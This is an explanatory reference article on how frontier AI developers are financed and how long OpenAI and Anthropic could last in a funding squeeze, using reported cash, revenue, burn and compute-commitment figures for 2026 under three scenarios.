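# Which frontier AI developers would survive a funding squeeze, and what that would mean for safety

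## What is a funding squeeze, and who pays for frontier AI?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The main American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX). Amazon and Microsoft also train models, and they rent computing power to the others. Most of these companies spend more on building AI models than they earn from them, so the work depends on money from other sources. A funding squeeze is a period in which new equity (money from selling shares) and new debt become scarce or much more expensive for AI companies. A squeeze would hurt some developers far more than others, and the survivors would decide how carefully to test the next models and how fast to release them.

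### Why the money goes out first

A developer earns nothing from a model until customers can use it. Before then, it has to secure compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that train and run AI models. It also has to pay researchers for experiments, many of which fail, then carry out the final training run and test the result. By the time the model is bringing in money, the developer is already paying for its successor.

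Anthropic's accounts show the pattern most clearly, because the company had to publish them in October 2026 before its first sale of shares to the public. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, calculated that serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of the $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of the year, while training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. Revenue over the same six months was $16.29 billion, which easily covered the cost of running Claude for customers, but most of the compute went on work that customers had not yet paid for. Anthropic also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to estimate future demand and risks turning customers away if it buys too little or paying for idle machines if it buys too much.

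The hyperscalers, which own very large data centres and mostly rent them out, face the same gap on a larger scale. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta need about $730 billion for capital spending in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time*. (Meta builds for its own use, but analysts usually count it with the rest.)

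### Where the money comes from, and how it dries up

The most secure source of funding is profit from another business, because no lender or new investor has to agree to the spending. Google can largely pay for DeepMind, its chips and its data centres out of advertising, as the economics newsletter econjared points out, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable source of profit. This money runs short if the older business weakens or if AI spending outgrows it, as AI spending has already begun to do. In June 2025 five large technology companies were putting a record 60% of their operating cash flow into capital spending, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. The Week's *The AI bubble* reports that by late 2026 the hyperscalers' spending had exceeded their cash reserves, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had borrowed about $214 billion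 that year, up from $83 billion in 2025.

A company never has to repay the money it raises by selling shares, but each sale shrinks the existing owners' stake. Raising $80 billion means selling just under 4% of a company valued at $2 trillion before the sale, and more than 7% of one valued at $1 trillion. A falling share price therefore makes raising money this way more expensive for owners well before it becomes impossible. If the price keeps falling, companies start to postpone share sales. By late October 2026, choppy markets were already leading companies to delay their listings, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), though Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale at the same time.

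Borrowing doesn't dilute ownership, but a company must pay interest and repay its debts however the business performs. AI companies borrow through bonds, bank loans and private credit (funds that lend outside the public bond market). They also use leases, in which a separate company borrows to buy chips and rents them to the developer. Companies can lose access to debt because it becomes too expensive or because lenders reach their limits. Investment funds cap how much they will lend to any one borrower or industry, and Goldman Sachs analysts, whose research Inc. Russia (2026) summarised, think these caps are becoming the main limit on new AI debt, even for financially sound companies. Banks face similar limits. Citi and JPMorgan have explored transferring AI-linked loans to others, partly to make room for new ones, according to newmoney's *Το αδιαφανές πλέγμα των $4 τρισ. που τρομάζει τις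 κεντρικές τράπεζες* (2026). Even a company that seeks no additional money can run into trouble when its existing loans mature. The rating agency Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance debts due in 2027–29, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*.

The fourth source is investment by suppliers in their own customers, who spend the money on the suppliers' chips and data centres. Critics call this circular financing, and at least at this scale it is peculiar to the AI industry. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon has put $13 billion into Anthropic since 2023 and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in financing, in instalments as Anthropic reaches computing milestones, and that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. The Bank for International Settlements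 found that AI companies themselves supplied over half of the investment in the sector's firms from 2021 to 2025, according to The Week. The chipmaker Nvidia has the option to guarantee up to $125 billion of other companies' financing, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion* (2026).

One argument for these arrangements is that a supplier with a large stake in a customer has good reason to keep it in business. The US Federal Reserve accepts that the biggest firms might absorb losses that would otherwise spread. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the Fed also warns that those firms' true exposure could be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets suggest.

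Financing from a supplier can become more expensive when a developer weakens. Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by issuing the chip designer Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. The standard interest rate is 9%, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). Suppliers also depend on the same boom as their customers, so a slump that leaves a developer needing help would probably leave its supplier less able to provide it.

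### Runway, and the bills a company cannot cut

Runway is how long a company can keep going without new money:

Runway in months = (cash + undrawn credit) ÷ monthly cash burn

Cash burn is what the company spends each month beyond what it takes in. For example, a hypothetical developer with $30 billion in cash and $6 billion in unused bank credit takes in $3 billion a month and spends $6 billion, so it burns $3 billion a month and has a runway of 12 months. If monthly revenue falls by a third, to $2 billion, burn rises to $4 billion and the runway falls to nine months. If revenue holds and the company cuts spending by $1 billion a month, the runway rises to 18 months. A company whose burn is zero or negative won't run out of money at that rate.

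Much therefore depends on how far a company can cut its spending, which take-or-pay commitments limit. Under such a contract, a customer must pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon runs to April 2036. If Anthropic spends less than the $110 billion minimum, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

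Net loss, the figure that headlines about AI companies tend to feature, can be a poor guide to survival. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a change in "fair value", as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) noted. Lenders held notes that they could swap for Anthropic shares. As the company's valuation rose, so did the value of those notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

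Purchase and lease commitments barely affect today's loss but will require cash later. Anthropic had $70.7 billion of these obligations, mostly for computing, falling due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year. If sales had stayed at that level, these obligations would have exceeded a year's revenue by roughly $25 billion, before salaries. Sales were growing very fast, and the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit, so these figures don't imply a default, but a stall in sales would quickly start to use up those reserves.

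Kahn (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's contracts, meanwhile, let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend, which would narrow the mismatch between its commitments to buy compute and its customers' commitments to buy from it.

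These commitments are slightly less severe than they look, for two reasons. Developers start paying only as the supplier delivers capacity, so if a data centre is late, payments start late too. And the quoted totals, which range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion for Anthropic alone, come from different dates and combine firm purchases, leases and optional spending in different ways. The timing of payments matters more for runway than the total, and about half of the $900.9 billion is due after 2030.

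### Markets from October to early December 2026

The Nasdaq, the American share index with the most technology companies, last set a record on 6 October. In early November, after midterm voters backed limits on data centres, it entered a correction, conventionally a fall of 10% from a recent high (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). By 20 November it had lost all of its gains for the year, which had stood at almost 19% (Randewich, Valetkevitch and Carew, 2026, *AI tech rout prompts US investors to rush into value stocks*). Five days later it briefly passed the 20% fall that marks a bear market. On the same day Anthropic's market value dipped below $1 trillion, less than a week after its shares began trading (The Irish Times, 2026, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*). A modest rebound followed, but on 4 December the index lost nearly 2% and Nvidia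 more than 7% (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*).

Only part of the fall reflected investors' judgment of AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November and returned on the 23rd, and Nvidia is big enough to move an index on its own. Some fund managers called the fall an ordinary, if violent, correction. But it was steepest among companies that borrow to build. The Week reported that Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent out AI data centres and carry heavy debts, were both 70% below their peaks.

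Interest rates probably matter more for a squeeze than share prices do. Ten-year US government bonds yielded around 5% on 20 November and 4.82% on the 25th, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described government yields in several advanced economies as near two-decade highs. Companies pay the government rate plus a margin for risk. Mint put that margin at about 0.95 percentage points for borrowers with good credit ratings, up from 0.74 a year earlier, and at nearly 3.5 points for AI borrowers with weak ratings. On those figures, a company with a good rating could borrow at a little under 6%, while an AI company with a weak one would pay more than 8%.

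Estimates of how much the industry borrowed in 2026 differ. The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Goldman Sachs counted $687 billion by 3 November. Another market estimate was $599 billion, and The Week gave $850 billion for the United States without saying what it included. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) attributes the gap between the Federal Reserve's figure and the $599 billion estimate to different definitions. The Federal Reserve leaves out some private placements, for instance, so one total should not be treated as part of the other.

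The big companies' debt is also smaller than their other commitments. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that in the second quarter, seven of them had less than $1 trillion of debt on their balance sheets, but more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments and nearly $1 trillion in leases that had yet to start. Some of this will never become a cash loss, since a guarantee costs nothing if the other party pays.

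To justify their spending, AI companies would need $2.4–3.0 trillion a year in additional AI revenue by 2030, according to independent estimates compared by econjared. That is five to six times what AI brings in now. The Week gives $3.5 trillion by 2032. A year earlier, the consultancy Bain put the requirement at $2 trillion and expected the industry to fall $800 billion short. All of these estimates depend on judgements about how fast chips lose value and what return investors should expect, and their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions. They also cover the industry as a whole, so they can't be used to predict which company will fail. One of econjared's two writers thinks that trillions in profit will come eventually, but too slowly for the present spending. Revenue that arrives three years late would do little to help a company with a year of runway.

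### Three scenarios

The scenarios below are this reference's own assumptions. They are tests to apply equally to every developer, with no probabilities attached.

- Scenario A: money is dearer but available. Companies can still sell shares and borrow, at lower valuations and higher interest rates.
- Scenario B: no new equity or debt is available for 12 months. Revenue holds at its last reported pace, meaning the latest published quarter multiplied by four.
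- Scenario C: no new equity or debt is available for 24 months, and AI revenue falls by a third from that pace.

In B and C, a company keeps its cash and can still draw on bank credit lines it signed before the squeeze. New funding stops, including from suppliers. Supplier financing already under contract is harder to classify because its release often depends on milestones, so a developer that needs it to survive counts as surviving only narrowly. In C, only AI revenue falls, including the rent that AI developers pay to cloud companies. Revenue from advertising, retail and rocket launches continues as before.

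Late 2026 looks like Scenario A. On 19 November, with US share indexes at seven-month lows, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, worth roughly $81 billion (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). In the same week, SpaceX raised $32 billion of debt for chips (Business Standard, *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*, 2026). Scenario B is more favourable to the specialist AI companies than it may seem, because it separates funding from revenue more cleanly than is likely in practice. Anthropic has disclosed that "a significant portion" of its customers are AI start-ups that depend on venture capital. If investors stopped funding those start-ups, Anthropic would lose some sales too, which Scenario C allows for.

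Each developer enters these tests with a different mix of payers.

| Developer | Main payer | Also draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Profits from advertising and other businesses | Bonds |
| Microsoft | Profits from software and cloud | Bonds |
| Amazon | Profits from cloud and retail | Bonds |
| Meta | Profits from advertising | Bonds, share sales |
| xAI | Its parent, SpaceX | SpaceX's shareholders and lenders |
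| Anthropic | Customers and shareholders | Suppliers, leases |
| OpenAI | Customers and private investors | Suppliers |

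## How long could OpenAI last without new money?

OpenAI can probably get through 2027 on the money it already has if its revenue grows as fast as it expects. If funding and growth both stopped, it could still last a year or more, but only if it halted its expansion and its suppliers agreed to that. These answers rest on incomplete accounts because OpenAI is a private company and its listing documents are still confidential. Nearly every figure below comes from a leak or from investors who spoke to reporters.

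### What the accounts show

The most reliable figures, which are also the oldest, come from leaked audited accounts that Zitron (2026) published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and the Financial Times verified. In 2025 OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Research and development cost $19.18 billion. The direct cost of providing its products was $7.5 billion, or about 57 cents for each dollar of revenue. The net loss was larger, at $38.5 billion, mainly because of a fair-value charge like Anthropic's.

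The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's updates to its investors. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, roughly 50% more than in the second quarter. The operating loss rose more slowly, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Other reports put the third-quarter loss at about $13.5 billion, which is compatible with the lower figure because that figure leaves out $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The lower figure is the better guide to runway because paying people in shares uses no cash.

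Reports of annualised revenue, which usually multiply one month's sales by 12, have been less consistent. In late September the reported figure was about $70 billion, but documents then shared with OpenAI's backers showed a figure close to $50 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the higher figure counted gross revenue from partnerships, to make comparison with Anthropic easier. The scenarios here use third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, which gives $40 billion.

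Cash burn matters most for survival, but the evidence for it is thinner. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's finances. The 2026 figure is roughly 80% above an earlier forecast, which implies that the forecast was about $25 billion. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the numbers, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The numbers fit the known losses, since four quarters of losses like the third quarter's would total about $44 billion.

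### An estimate of the cash

OpenAI has published no balance sheet for 2026, so its cash has to be estimated from the money that came in and went out. The table gives a higher and a lower estimate for the end of the year, in billions of dollars.

| | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in early 2026 | 40 | 25 |
| March funding round, payments received | 87 | 67 |
| Autumn funding round | 11 | 11 |
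| Cash burn in 2026 | −45 | −45 |
| Cash at the end of 2026 | 93 | 58 |
| Unused bank credit | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total available | 97.5 | 62.5 |

The two starting points come from different reports. Zitron found that OpenAI had just over $50 billion of assets at the end of 2025, almost half of it in cash. Jacobs reported in *OpenAI lands record $110 billion investment backed by Nvidia, Amazon, and SoftBank* that the company had about $40 billion on its balance sheet a couple of months later. Short-term investments may account for the difference.

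In March OpenAI announced it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, but it did not receive all the money at once. Jacobs reported that Amazon would pay $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion only if OpenAI listed its shares or developed artificial general intelligence (AI that broadly matches human abilities). Both estimates leave out the $35 billion. Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank each promised $30 billion in three instalments. The higher estimate assumes that both have paid in full, and the lower one that each still owes a third.

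Bank credit adds little to how long OpenAI could last. *Facing $14B losses in 2026, OpenAI is now seeking $100B in funding* (Buntz, 2026) described a $4 billion credit facility that was largely undrawn in January. In July Bank of America extended a $520 million credit line, which was enough to make the bank one of OpenAI's largest lenders, according to CNA's *BofA extends first $520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO*. The estimates assume that OpenAI has not drawn on either since.

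### What OpenAI plans to spend

In February OpenAI told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. By July the figure had risen to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Under the July plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, revenue would rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, totaling $840 billion over the five years. Compute and $262 billion of other costs would exceed revenue by $278 billion, which investors or lenders would have to cover. OpenAI expected the money it raised in March to run out in 2028.

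OpenAI has not yet had to publish a schedule of when its compute payments fall due, as Anthropic has, but the forecasts allow a rough estimate. Revenue of $35 billion and burn of $45 billion imply total spending of about $80 billion in 2026. For 2027, revenue of $105 billion and burn of $40 billion imply $145 billion. Subtracting both from the July plan leaves almost $900 billion for 2028–30, or about $300 billion a year. The estimate mixes forecasts made months apart and includes costs other than compute, but most of the plan clearly falls after 2027.

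Not all of this spending is under contract. OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments by the summer, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Some of those contracts may run past 2030, so the difference between the two totals doesn't show how much OpenAI could still drop.

Very little of this appears on OpenAI's balance sheet. In June the company had no debt and was spending only $46 million a quarter on capital investment, because it rents its data centres instead of building them (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). The rent it owes for years ahead is much like debt, though landlords may be easier to bargain with than bondholders.

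### The autumn funding round

In September 2026, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and the company cut its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Its earlier rounds since ChatGPT's launch had usually exceeded their targets, according to Exame (2026).

Reports differ on how much the round has raised. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts that on 2 November the Wall Street Journal put the total at less than half of the original $30 billion. Deutscher reported that investors wired $11 billion four days later, with up to $9 billion more possible. CNBC's sources said the following week that the round had raised $15 billion. Some of the extra $4 billion may have been promised but not yet paid, or it may have arrived in between. At the start of December the round was still open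 and OpenAI had given investors more time. The cash estimate above counts only the $11 billion.

OpenAI's planned stock market listing has also slipped. The company filed confidentially in June and had hoped to list in 2026. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) says he cited concerns about AI safety. Tom's Hardware noted that some experts suspected another motive, doubts about how public investors would value a company with such losses. OpenAI is now aiming for the first half of 2027. Before the autumn round opened, The Straits Times' *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030* reported that new private money could let it wait one or two quarters longer.

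Waiting to list is risky for OpenAI because Amazon's $35 billion may depend on the listing and because OpenAI's valuation could fall in the meantime. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improved, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Another investor, who had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, said of the two valuations, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

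OpenAI could borrow instead, but it has no credit rating from the major agencies. Many lenders use ratings to decide how much to lend and at what rate, so an unrated company generally pays more. OpenAI had this problem in 2025, when it tried to finance its own data centres. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* reports that lenders offered much better terms if a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease. OpenAI ended up renting. Banks have also been wary of accepting its shares as security. SoftBank's attempt to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI stake stalled until SoftBank offered its own guarantee (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*).

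### The three scenarios

Each calculation starts on 1 January 2027 with the total available in the cash estimate. "Frozen" spending stays at the third-quarter pace of about $84 billion a year, which is that quarter's $10 billion of revenue plus its $10.9 billion loss, multiplied by four. "Planned" spending is the $145 billion implied for 2027. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year, and the last column gives the runway on the lower and higher cash estimates.

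| Scenario | Revenue | Spending | Burn | Runway in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, forecast met | 105 | 145 | 40 | 19–29 |
| B, spending frozen | 40 | 84 | 44 | 17–27 |
| B, spending as planned | 40 | 145 | 105 | 7–11 |
| C, spending frozen | 27 | 84 | 57 | 13–21 |
| C, spending as planned | 27 | 145 | 118 | 6–10 |

**Scenario A.** OpenAI passes. If it meets its forecast, it ends 2027 with $18–53 billion in cash even if it raises nothing. If revenue only doubles, to $70 billion, OpenAI would take in $35 billion less than planned. If its direct costs also fell in proportion, at the 2025 rate of 57 cents per dollar of sales, burn would rise to about $55 billion and the company would end the year with $3–38 billion. It would need new money, but in this scenario it could raise it. Selling $40 billion of shares would dilute existing owners by about 3% at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and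 by just under 5% at $800 billion. Borrowing the same amount at 8%, roughly what AI companies with weak ratings pay, would add $3.2 billion a year in interest.

**Scenario B.** OpenAI survives this scenario if its suppliers let it grow more slowly than it had promised. If it kept to its 2027 plan while revenue stayed at $40 billion, it would run out of money before the 12 months were over. To last the year, it would have to cut planned spending by about $8 billion on the higher cash estimate, or $43 billion on the lower one. Even the larger cut, nearly 30% of the plan, would leave OpenAI spending more than it did in 2026.

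OpenAI would probably fail **Scenario C** without help. Its reserves and revenue of about $27 billion a year would cover $58–75 billion of spending in each of the two years, which is less than it would need even if it froze spending. Under the most favourable assumptions, with the higher cash estimate and direct costs that fall in line with sales, the money would last almost exactly the full 24 months. OpenAI would then have no cash left, and it would get that far only if suppliers had waived every planned increase in spending for those two years.

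### What OpenAI could put off

OpenAI could most easily drop capacity that nobody has built yet. In July Nvidia was in talks to guarantee $250 billion (S$322 billion) of financing for a 10-gigawatt data centre in Ohio, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026). OpenAI would lease the centre, with a first phase due by 2028. A squeeze would probably stall that project before it cost OpenAI much. OpenAI also has some room to cut back on Stargate, the data-centre venture it announced with SoftBank and others in January 2025. Buntz reported that the partners had committed $52 billion of the advertised $500 billion, including $19 billion from OpenAI, and that the rest depended on debt that nobody had yet secured.

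Contracts with suppliers that are already building are harder to escape. OpenAI agreed in February to spend $100 billion on Amazon's chips and computing over eight years, on top of an earlier $38 billion deal. It also has an agreement with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, and the two companies reportedly share the risk of cost overruns. The penalties in these contracts are not public. If they resemble Anthropic's agreement with Amazon, OpenAI could not cancel on its own, but it could ask to take capacity later or spread the payments over more years. A supplier would be more likely to refuse if it could rent the same machines to someone else at a similar price. In a general squeeze it probably couldn't, so accepting less from OpenAI might be better than forcing it into bankruptcy. But Oracle and some other suppliers have heavy debts and may need the full payments on time.

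OpenAI has the least flexibility on bills for machines it already uses. In 2025 it incurred $17.2 billion in expenses with Microsoft alone, and it still owed $3.6 billion of that at the end of the year.

Most of the cuts would fall on training, because serving customers brings in money sooner. Of the Microsoft expenses, OpenAI classed $10.6 billion as research and development and $6 billion as direct costs of revenue. But cancelling a training run doesn't save much if OpenAI still has to pay for the chips. To save money, OpenAI would have to get a supplier to take the capacity back or use it to serve customers instead of renting more.

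OpenAI could still do a great deal of research on a frozen budget. If research kept its 2025 share of spending, about 56%, it would get $47 billion a year, more than twice what OpenAI spent on research in 2025. In Scenario C, closing the gap by cutting research alone would reduce that $47 billion by between a sixth and just over half, before any savings from serving fewer customers. OpenAI could keep training models in either case, but it would find it much harder to keep up with a rival whose computing budget was still growing.

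### Why it might survive, and why it might not

OpenAI earns very little from most of its users. It told the Financial Times that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million pay. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in August the company's advertising business was on course to bring in $1 billion a year. That is less than a dollar a year for each free user. Raising it to $10 would bring in about $11 billion a year, though heavier advertising could drive some people away.

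Growth has also picked up. Revenue rose 18% in the second quarter, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*, before the 50% jump in the third. Businesses now provide most of OpenAI's sales. To reach $105 billion in 2027, revenue would have to grow by about 32% every quarter from the end-of-year level implied by OpenAI's 2026 forecast. That is slower than in the third quarter but much faster than in the second. OpenAI has tripled its revenue in a year before, from $3.7 billion in 2024, but that meant adding $9 billion of sales, far less than the $70 billion it would have to add in 2027.

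Its partners have strong reasons to help. SoftBank has put more than $60 billion into OpenAI, and Nvidia and Amazon would lose both an investment and a large customer if it failed. Microsoft has a fallback, because it holds a licence to OpenAI's core technology. But partners who want to help may not be able to. SoftBank funded its latest $30 billion commitment with an unsecured 12-month loan of $40 billion, according to Liberal.gr's *Νέο δάνειο 40 δισ. δολαρίων της SoftBank παραπέμπει σε δημόσια προσφορά* (2026). It has to repay or refinance that loan by about March 2027. A listing in 2026 might have provided the cash, but it may now come too late.

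The main reason to doubt that OpenAI could last without new money is the size of its losses. It lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025. econjared calculated that this was more than double Uber's rate in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999, two companies that optimists often cite as proof that early losses don't matter. By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had reduced the loss to $1.09 per dollar of revenue, or about $1.35 including stock pay, but its costs were still more than twice its revenue. Competition could slow further progress. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers, and econjared points out that some large companies, including AT&T, are switching more of their work to open-source models, which they can use without paying the developer.

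OpenAI's forecasts don't settle the question. Early in 2026 it expected $30 billion of revenue that year and possibly more than $60 billion in 2027, and it has since raised both figures. But faster growth has so far required more cash. OpenAI is on course to beat the 2026 revenue forecast by $5 billion while burning $20 billion more than it planned.

Which of the two cases applies depends on whether OpenAI's compute bills can fall when its revenue does. In Scenario B, freezing spending adds about 16 months to the runway on the higher cash estimate. Uncertainty over how much cash OpenAI holds changes the same result by about 10 months. If revenue does triple in 2027, whether the bills can fall may not matter that year. If growth falls well short while funding is scarce, OpenAI's survival will depend on contract terms it has not published and on suppliers that may be short of money themselves.

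## Is Anthropic still dependent on investors?

Anthropic could pay its bills through 2028 without raising any more money, even if it lost a third of its sales. But its reserves came from investors, not profits, and it has promised to buy so much computing that its revenue has to keep growing. If sales stayed at their third-quarter level, they would no longer cover the compute bill in 2027, and Anthropic would have to draw on its reserves, which would run out between mid-2029 and about the end of 2030. These estimates are more reliable than those for OpenAI because Anthropic published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 26 October and the amendments that followed in November.

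### Profits, losses and cash in 2026

The table gives Anthropic's results in billions of dollars.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute costs | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating result | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Net result | −14.4 | −66.3 | −23.3 |

The second- and third-quarter results come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Most of the first-quarter figures were calculated by subtracting those results from the nine-month totals in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The split of compute costs between the first two quarters is an estimate based on Anthropic's statement that it earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter. The adjusted result excludes items such as share-based pay, so it is the closest match to OpenAI's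 $10.9 billion loss used earlier.

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter but returned to a loss in the third. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) gives two main reasons. The company spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and it recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The expensive computing is a more lasting problem, since Anthropic expects to use more of it in the near term. Revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.72.

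*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. By the end of September, the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Most of that money was added in 2026, as Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts the balance at the end of 2025 at only $20.3 billion.

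Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was a fair-value charge that used no cash. The charge came mostly from notes held by Amazon. Anthropic had borrowed $6.2 billion on them, but by the end of June the right to swap them for shares had made them worth $108.6 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026). Converting them dilutes Anthropic's other shareholders. The operating loss was only $0.7 billion. Most of the remaining $7.7 billion probably came from accounting entries for financing deals with partners.

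### The money in hand

In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC raised another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal. All six make or supply the chips or computing Anthropic uses, so almost a quarter of the $107.3 billion total came from its suppliers.

A small part of the money raised in the IPO went to existing shareholders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows them selling 23.6 million of the shares, which matches the seven co-founders' planned sales listed in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). At $83 a share, the sellers would have received about $2 billion, leaving Anthropic with about $105 billion before bankers' fees.

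| Estimated position at the end of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | 132 |
| November share sales | 105 |
| Cash burn, October to December | −3 |
| Cash at the end of 2026 | 234 |
| Unused bank credit | 15 |
| Total available | 249 |

The $3 billion of burn assumes that revenue stays flat in the fourth quarter while payments under the compute contracts rise. Even if burn were $13 billion, the total would be at least two and a half times the higher estimate for OpenAI.

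### How fast the compute bill rises

These are the largest contracts with a stated amount, as Tom's Hardware compiled them from the October filing. Nscale and Lambda are specialist data-centre companies.

| Supplier | $ billion | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | Five years from each delivery | Only on a default |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
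| Google | At least 114.5 | July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least 110 | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | May 2033 | Only on a breach, or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed deliveries |
| Lambda | 41.3 | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site |

The contracts total $637 billion. All except the SpaceX deal are hard to leave, and these make up 81% of the total. An earlier draft of the filing described about 80% of a $518 billion total as non-cancellable or take-or-pay, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If the same share applied to the latest total of $900.9 billion, Anthropic would have little room to withdraw from about $720 billion of it, but nobody has published that split.

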